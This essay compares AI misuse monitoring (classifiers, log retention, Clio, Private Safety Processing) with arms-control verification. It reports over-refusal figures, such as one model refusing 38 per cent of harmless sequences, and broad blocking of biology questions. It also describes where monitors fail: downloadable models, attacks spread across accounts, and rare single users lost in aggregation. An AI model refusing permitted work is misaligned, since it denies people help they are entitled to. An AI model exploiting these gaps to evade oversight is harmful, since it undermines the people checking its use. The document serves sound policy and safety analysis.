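A treaty can set a threshold of two kilograms of plutonium that will mean the same thing in ten years, but harmful intent has no comparable unit. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company blocked almost all biology questions because it had concluded that the model could give an attacker significant help not available elsewhere. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology questions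 sent to Opus 5 by about 85 per cent. A patient's question about laboratory results might have been blocked in June but not in August, although the danger of the question had not changed.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some questions that are very likely harmless, to leave a margin of safety. Warhead inspectors would do the opposite and set their test so that genuine items almost never fail. Both choices are reasonable, because a false alarm about a warhead amounts to accusing a government of cheating, whereas a false alarm in Fable 5 usually means that the user gets an answer from a weaker model.

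Even an expert may not be able to tell from the text what a user intends. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Requests for help with that kind of research could look much like requests for help with a poison.

The verdict also depends on the model. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports tests in which three general-purpose Claude models screened 844 records of toxin and harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 let every toxin through. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent of the toxins and 7 per cent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 and 38 per cent. A refusal does not prove that the model recognised a toxin, and counting refusals as detections changed the measured detection rate about tenfold. Claims about how well a model detects biological threats therefore mean little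 unless testers explain how they counted refusals.

The models that the classifiers monitor change too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A company that updates either the model or its classifier must retest the two together, whereas an old Apple computer comparing gamma rays can run the same program indefinitely.

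Both companies avoid some of these judgments by checking the customer instead. Anthropic's verification programme gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability (OpenAI, 2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that only a group of testers would initially get its most advanced cyber abilities. SecureDNA's exemptions work similarly and reduce privacy in the same way, because people doing the most sensitive work have to identify themselves.

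### After a flag

A flag can have consequences beyond a blocked answer. SC Media reported OpenAI's statement that it may send unsafe cyber requests to a less capable model or escalate them for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. *Our commitment to community safety* describes how OpenAI handles possible violence. OpenAI reviews the activity in context, because software can detect a worrying signal without determining what the user meant. It may then dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for more detailed human review. A ban can cover the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI also refers some cases to the police.

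OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company gave no earlier figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number is rising. It plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

Anthropic has reported users as well. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. In another case, a user in San Francisco allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company made both reports within six weeks and had published no threshold for either.

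Neither case involved a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom had in mind. Companies also look for fraud, stolen passwords and images of child abuse, which American law requires them to report. Their monitoring is therefore much wider than bounded catastrophe surveillance. A company could run a separate, narrower check for catastrophic misuse, but a user would gain little privacy from it as long as the broader checks could still send the same conversation to a reviewer.

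### Looking for patterns without reading the logs

Many business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the AI company checked each request and then discarded it. This protects privacy well, but it can miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic's main examples of such attacks are espionage, extortion and the use of stolen passwords.

Since 9 June 2026, most of these customers have had to accept 30 days of storage to use Anthropic's most capable models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, according to the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept. Content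 that breaks the usage policy can be kept for up to two years, according to *Security & governance*, a guide for business customers.

Banks, hospitals and law firms found this difficult, because many must follow rules about who may see their data. Both companies responded with designs that leave the logs under the customer's control.

OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that if the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child abuse, which it keeps for manual review.

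Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the logs in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic runs the detection software over a moving window of recent traffic, and the flags go to the customer's staff. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review.

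| Arrangement | Nothing flagged | Something flagged | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day storage | No employee can read the text | Approved reviewers may read it | In service since June 2026 |
| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's staff see nothing | OpenAI sees category and severity; the customer sees the full alert | In tests in August 2026, with release planned from September |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic's staff see nothing | The customer's staff see the flag | Phased release from autumn 2026 |

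OpenAI's design is the closest of the three to a warhead information barrier. If there were eight categories and four levels of severity, for example, an alert could carry at most five bits of information. But OpenAI controls the software that searches the logs, so it could in principle get around this limit by repeatedly changing what the software looks for, just as an inspector who chose the thresholds could work out a warhead's mass. Warhead designers deal with this by fixing the tests in advance, which is hard to do when the classifier needs regular updates.

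OpenAI may restrict an account because of a false alarm that its staff cannot check. The customer can then choose to share the conversations to clear its name. An innocent host whose warhead fails a test has much the same choice.

Anthropic's design avoids this by giving the alert to the customer. In arms-control terms, the host gets the result and the inspector may not. Help Net Security wrote in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". This works well against a thief or a dishonest employee, but badly if the people who receive the alert are the ones misusing the model.

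OpenAI's announcement does not explain how its software will read stored text without giving its staff the keys. One possible method is to decrypt the text only inside a trusted execution environment, after attestation has confirmed which code is running there. Since 2024, Apple's Private Cloud Compute has used protected servers to process requests too demanding for a phone, and Meta has built a similar system for WhatsApp. Both show that a company can process ordinary requests without its staff reading them, but neither was built to detect catastrophic misuse.

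Anthropic's linear probe uses little compute, but it would be awkward to protect in this way. It reads the main model's activations, so it has to run alongside that model, and current protected environments are generally unsuitable for the largest models. A separate classifier is smaller than the main model and would be easier to protect, but checking every request with one would take more compute than using the probe.

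### Clio and the problem of small groups

A company may also want to know how people use its model in general. Anthropic's system for this is called Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. A language model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. The system groups similar descriptions together and summarises each group.
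3. It removes groups with few conversations or few users. The minimum might be 50 conversations.
4. Another language model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.

Analysts can then read the summaries without reading the conversations. They see a group about tax returns if 4,000 people ask for help with them, but they don't see a group if only three people ask about something unusual.

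Removing small groups protects privacy, but it also removes the cases that matter most in a search for catastrophic misuse, because one person planning an attack will not form a group of 50. An analyst could still notice a large campaign or a new kind of misuse that the classifiers had not been trained to find. Clio is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for than for finding one dangerous user. Similarly, random checks in a data centre can catch large-scale cheating but will usually miss a single request.

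*Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could survive all the steps, especially if the steps fail in the same way. This is a realistic concern because language models do much of the work at several stages and may miss the same details. The paper also warns that a summary can expose a community even when it identifies nobody in it. *CLIOPATRA* is an outside study of how private information can still leak through. Anthropic regularly audits the system, but the system cannot give the kind of mathematical guarantee that Princeton's flat neutron counts give when everything works as intended.

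### Who should hold the logs

The security argument for keeping logs is that capable attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. A state programme could divide its work among many accounts, and checking one request at a time would be unlikely to detect it.

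Storing conversations threatens privacy because they can later be used for another purpose. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing the company wanted them as evidence. A promise to delete data after 30 days does not protect users when an exception, such as a court order, applies. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* argues that conversations with AI need a protection like legal privilege, and that even the company's employees should not be able to read them. But it also proposes exceptions for threats to life, plans to harm others and dangers to society such as a massive cyberattack. Someone has to decide which conversations fall under these exceptions, so Brinsa's complaint about unpublished thresholds matters.

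Anthropic consulted a group that includes the heads of information security at the largest American banks. Anthropic reports that its customers generally understood why logs help catch attackers, but many wanted their own trained staff to review the alerts. They disagreed with Anthropic more about who should hold the data than about whether to monitor.

Consumers have not had the same choice. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations before it introduced the 30-day rule for businesses. The customers with the most bargaining power have received the strongest barriers, although a consumer may have just as much to lose if a stranger reads a conversation about their health.

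### Models that nobody monitors

None of these systems cover a downloaded model that someone runs on their own computer. The developer never receives the requests, so it has nothing to classify and no account to ban. This is undeclared activity, and better monitoring at the large companies does not reduce it.

Monitoring is more useful the further downloadable models are behind the monitored ones. Anthropic blocked biology questions because Fable 5 could offer help that attackers could not get elsewhere. If a downloadable model could give the same help, a careful attacker would have no reason to ask Fable 5. Monitoring the strongest models therefore delays attackers' access to such help, and its value depends partly on what others do in the meantime.

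OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar argument about cyberattacks. It describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which defenders should find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. It also proposes that governments require services that host AI models to secure the systems they control. Such services could check requests to downloadable models as OpenAI checks requests to its own, although the proposal is about security and does not call for these checks. Users would have to secure their systems too, but someone could still misuse a model on a computer they had secured.

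A person planning a biological attack with a private model may still need to buy DNA, which gives a supplier that screens orders a chance to stop them. But a cyberattack may not require any purchase that a supplier could check.

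## What a filtered check cannot settle: hidden activity, false alarms and widening scope

An AI company cannot check requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer, just as a warhead detector cannot measure a warhead that stays in a bunker. A better filter would not reveal either kind of undeclared activity. An inspector has to look for it using other sources, such as production records, satellite images, electricity use, purchases, informants and spies. How well this works depends mostly on what the host is hiding.

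### Looking for what nobody declared

Warheads are hard to find because they fit inside ordinary buildings and their radiation is too weak to detect from far away. Missile silos are much easier to find because they are large, fixed and look unlike civilian buildings. Instead of searching for warheads, inspectors could work out how much plutonium the host has ever made and subtract what it has declared, but the records are never exact, so a gap can appear without any cheating. When the United States published its own plutonium accounts in 1996, the recorded total was 2.8 tonnes higher than the measured one, a difference large enough for hundreds of bombs.

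AI chips are easier to count because so few companies can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. A large cluster also needs a lot of power, so other governments have a good chance of spotting it. Harack and colleagues think governments can learn roughly what computing and power infrastructure a rival has without the rival's help, but not the details of what the computers are doing.

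Small errors matter for chips too. If manufacturers had shipped five million chips and governments could trace 99 per cent of them, 50,000 would be missing. Many of those might be broken or lost, but together they could form a large hidden cluster. Harack and colleagues also assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to train large models across several sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then also have to find small data centres, which are harder to spot.

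Undeclared biological work is probably the hardest to find. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after it joined the 1972 convention, and Western governments learned how big it was mainly from scientists who defected.

Even with a complete list of chips, an inspector could miss dangerous AI development. Several companies could share one training run so that each stayed below the limit, and the inspector would have to notice that their work was connected. Daley also points out that better algorithms could produce a dangerous model with a permitted amount of computing, which would leave no violation to find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) goes further and argues that counting and capping does not suit AI at all, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a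 class of weapons. This is a good reason not to treat a chip count as a measure of capability, but it is a weaker objection to Daley's test case, which mainly requires governments to declare large training runs.

People who work on a secret project may be the best source of evidence about it, which is one reason the United Nations paper recommends protecting whistleblowers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending inspectors to work beside a laboratory's staff. The inspectors could question employees, examine the hardware and direct AI agents to search the company's data for possible violations. This would probably reveal much of the laboratory's undeclared activity, but the inspectors could see almost everything, which is close to the opposite of an information barrier. They would still learn little about a secret government site that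 nobody had told them about.

### A million checks and one violation

When violations are very rare, most alarms are false even if the test is very good. Suppose a monitor makes a million checks, only one of which involves a real violation. If it detects 99 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm for 0.01 per cent of permitted activity, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one true one.

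| | Checks | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 1 | 0.99 |
| Permitted activity | 999,999 | About 100 |

The share of alarms that are real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. Investigators would have to look into about 100 innocent cases to find the guilty one. Detecting every violation would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, which is the rate that Fetter and Cochran proposed for warheads. Anthropic's newest classifier flagged about 500 requests in every million.

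The same monitor's alarms would be much more reliable in a warhead inspection where cheating was common. If 100 out of 1,000 warheads were fakes, it would raise about 99 real alarms and probably no false ones. To judge how seriously to take an alarm, an inspector therefore needs some idea of how common violations are, as well as the monitor's error rate.

Repeating the test helps if the false alarms come from random errors, such as noise in a detector. In the illustration, a second test would clear nearly all of the 100 innocent cases and confirm the real violation 99 times out of 100. But a second test would not help if the innocent activity itself caused the alarm. For example, a vaccine laboratory's order for a gene from a dangerous strain of bird flu will match the same entry on a hazard list every time.

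### Clearing an innocent host

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show why a check failed, so somebody has to examine more data to find out whether the host cheated, and those data are usually what the barrier protects. Baker and colleagues note that if the host refuses to show them, inspectors could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make the refusal a violation. Such a rule would stop cheaters from using secrecy as an excuse, but it would also force an innocent host with a faulty detector to choose between revealing its secrets and looking guilty.

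One way to limit the damage is to disclose information in steps and stop as soon as the alarm turns out to be false. Apple (2021) designed such a process for detecting known images of child abuse among the photos that people stored in its iCloud service:

1. Child-protection organisations turn the known images into perceptual hashes. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash is designed to survive changes such as resizing or cropping. Apple encrypts the list of hashes and includes it in the phone's operating system.
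2. When a photo is about to go to iCloud, the phone compares it with the list. Nobody can read the result on the phone. It goes to Apple in an encrypted "safety voucher".
3. Apple can open the matching vouchers only after an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches. Until then Apple cannot even count the matches, because the phone mixes in dummy vouchers.
4. Once an account passes the threshold, Apple can open the matching vouchers but no others. Each contains something like a low-resolution copy of the photo.
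5. Software checks these copies against the known images using a second, independent hash.
6. A person looks at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-protection organisation. If they do not, the reviewer makes no report and asks Apple's engineers to find out what went wrong.

Apple tested the first hash on 100 million photos that did not show abuse and got three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have about a one in ten chance of at least one false match. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 false matches would be less than one in 10⁶⁰. But one person may have many nearly identical photos, so the errors might not be independent, and it made sense to have further checks for accounts that reached the threshold.

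The 30-match threshold works because Apple was looking for collections. People monitoring for catastrophes usually cannot wait for that many matches, because a single order for a pathogen's genes could be enough to cause one. Apple's later steps would be easier to apply to this kind of monitoring. A second test that fails in different ways from the first can clear many innocent people before anyone looks at their data, and false alarms can be sent to engineers as faults to fix.

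Governments would also need an agreed procedure. Under Daley's proposal, a jointly run technical body would compare narrow records of chip use with inventories and other evidence, then request managed access if something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counted as a significant breach. Consequences could begin with closer inspection and include suspending access to each other's markets. Daley also wants independent teams to test the equipment beforehand and report the uncertainty in their results. Inspectors would then know roughly how many faults to expect from an honest host and could more easily recognise a suspicious number.

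These steps cannot take too long. Daley writes that if inspectors confirm a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". An innocent host would usually prefer a slow investigation that reveals as little as possible, but that would give a guilty host time to finish the run.

### Who controls the list?

Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk report in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* that critics of Apple's plan largely accepted the security proofs for its cryptography but objected to the trust that users would have to place in the people running the system.

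*Bugs in Our Pockets*, one of the best-known critiques, by Abelson and colleagues, argues that many of the problems would affect any system that scans content on people's own devices. Canetti and colleagues summarise its objections and those of other critics. No technical measure limited the system to images of child abuse, so a government could press Apple to look for political material instead. A dishonest employee or a hacker could also add something to the list. Researchers also found that people could deliberately fool perceptual hashes, including Apple's.

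Apple originally planned to use a list from one American organisation. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that, after the criticism, Apple said it would flag only images supplied by organisations in more than one country, and made the threshold public. It also promised to publish a hash of the whole encrypted list so that people could check that their phones had the official version. Outside auditors could confirm that Apple had built the list only from entries the organisations had in common. Apple said it would refuse any request to add other kinds of images, and that its reviewers would not report them anyway.

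These replies answer some of the objections. The published hash would make it hard to give one person a special list, and the rule about different countries would stop a single government from adding an image, but two governments working together could still add one. The hash shows that the list has not changed, but not what is on it. An auditor could check that Apple had combined the lists correctly without seeing the original images, so the audit would not show that those images were of abuse. Canetti and colleagues add that Apple never specified the details of the audits.

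They also show how much can depend on the wording of a promise. The cryptography could support the promise that "the system reveals only images that an administrator has classified as child abuse," but not the promise that "the system reveals only images of child abuse," which also depends on the administrator's honesty and judgment. SecureDNA's list of hazards likewise depends on the honesty and judgment of whoever compiles it, especially for any secret entries.

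Canetti and colleagues found another weakness, which they believe nobody had discussed publicly. Apple stored photos using a method that gives identical encrypted files for identical photos, so the files could reveal which users had some of the listed images but too few to pass the threshold. The storage system could leak this information even if the private comparison worked as designed.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it told a child-safety group that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had argued.

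Designers can make it harder to widen the scope of monitoring, for instance by requiring both sides to sign any new program, as in Cankaya's sealed room. Canetti and colleagues mention methods by Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer for auditing Apple's system, which could prove that outside groups had approved the list or that a particular lawful image was not on it. Some instruments are also too simple to repurpose. A bubble detector responds to neutrons, and nobody can make it search for political material by editing a list, but software that compares hashes or classifies conversations has no such physical limit.

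Even with technical limits, someone must choose who can approve a change. If a system requires three signatures, a government could pass a law ordering a company to sign, and the system would then collect all three without any fault in the cryptography. Only law can restrict that power, and a later government can amend the law. A treaty offers somewhat better protection because each government can refuse to accept a change. The customers of a phone company or a DNA supplier normally have no veto, so they would need courts or independent regulators to act for them.

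### What a rival could infer

Daley's main argument is that better analysis helps inspectors catch violations but also helps them learn things the host never agreed to reveal. For example, a series of compliance certificates might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined these clues with satellite images, job advertisements and published research might work out when the next model was due. The host also has to worry about what a rival's future AI systems could infer from the same stored data.

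Daley thinks this could create a vicious circle. The host fears what a rival might infer, so it provides less data. The inspector is then less certain and asks for more access, while domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. These demands make the host more worried about spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

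A more optimistic Lawfare article argues that cryptography would let the United States and China check compliance with an AI treaty without giving away their secrets. Daley accepts that a well-specified zero-knowledge proof can, under stated assumptions, limit what its own messages reveal. But the proof cannot limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources, and governments must still decide how much risk to accept. Daley would require designers to test what a monitoring system leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions and combine the answers with other data. The host should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Nobody has shown that this is possible for large AI data centres when the inspector is a hostile state.

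The disagreement is partly about different kinds of evidence. A fixed number of pass-or-fail results limits what even a clever analyst can learn, but power records, chip inventories and interviews contain much more information. Inspectors need them to look for undeclared activity. Information barriers cannot do that job, and it is where Daley's warning applies most strongly.

### Politics or technology?

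Panda and McKeon acknowledge that the available technology has limited nuclear verification, but they think politics has limited it more. Recent history mostly supports them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concerns about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending New START's limits, and a better warhead detector would not have removed either. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice.

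Politics also affects how much evidence governments consider sufficient. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a test ban used a real technical problem. A country could make an underground explosion harder to detect, but nobody knew exactly how well this would work. Opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of undetected cheating as unacceptable, while supporters emphasised how difficult the deception would be and what would happen if it failed. More data could narrow the dispute but could not determine how much risk was tolerable.

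Others give technology more credit. The Center for Humane Technology says that countries could agree on nuclear limits "largely because of technology", since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they could check them. Harack and colleagues argue more specifically that new methods for verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War gave negotiators more options and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. *If you can't trust, then verify* notes that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Yet the two countries never agreed on a computer chip that both could trust, so the obstacle there was technical as well as political.

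AI Frontiers takes the political explanation furthest, arguing that human inspectors would be enough to verify an AI slowdown and that only political will is missing. This may be true if governments are willing to open their laboratories completely, but Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that they rarely are. A good information barrier would reduce the political will required. It would not help if governments wanted no limits at all, as seems to have been the case in much recent nuclear diplomacy.

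Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI is changing too quickly for a programme of that length, so Daley suggests shorter rounds of testing that could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.
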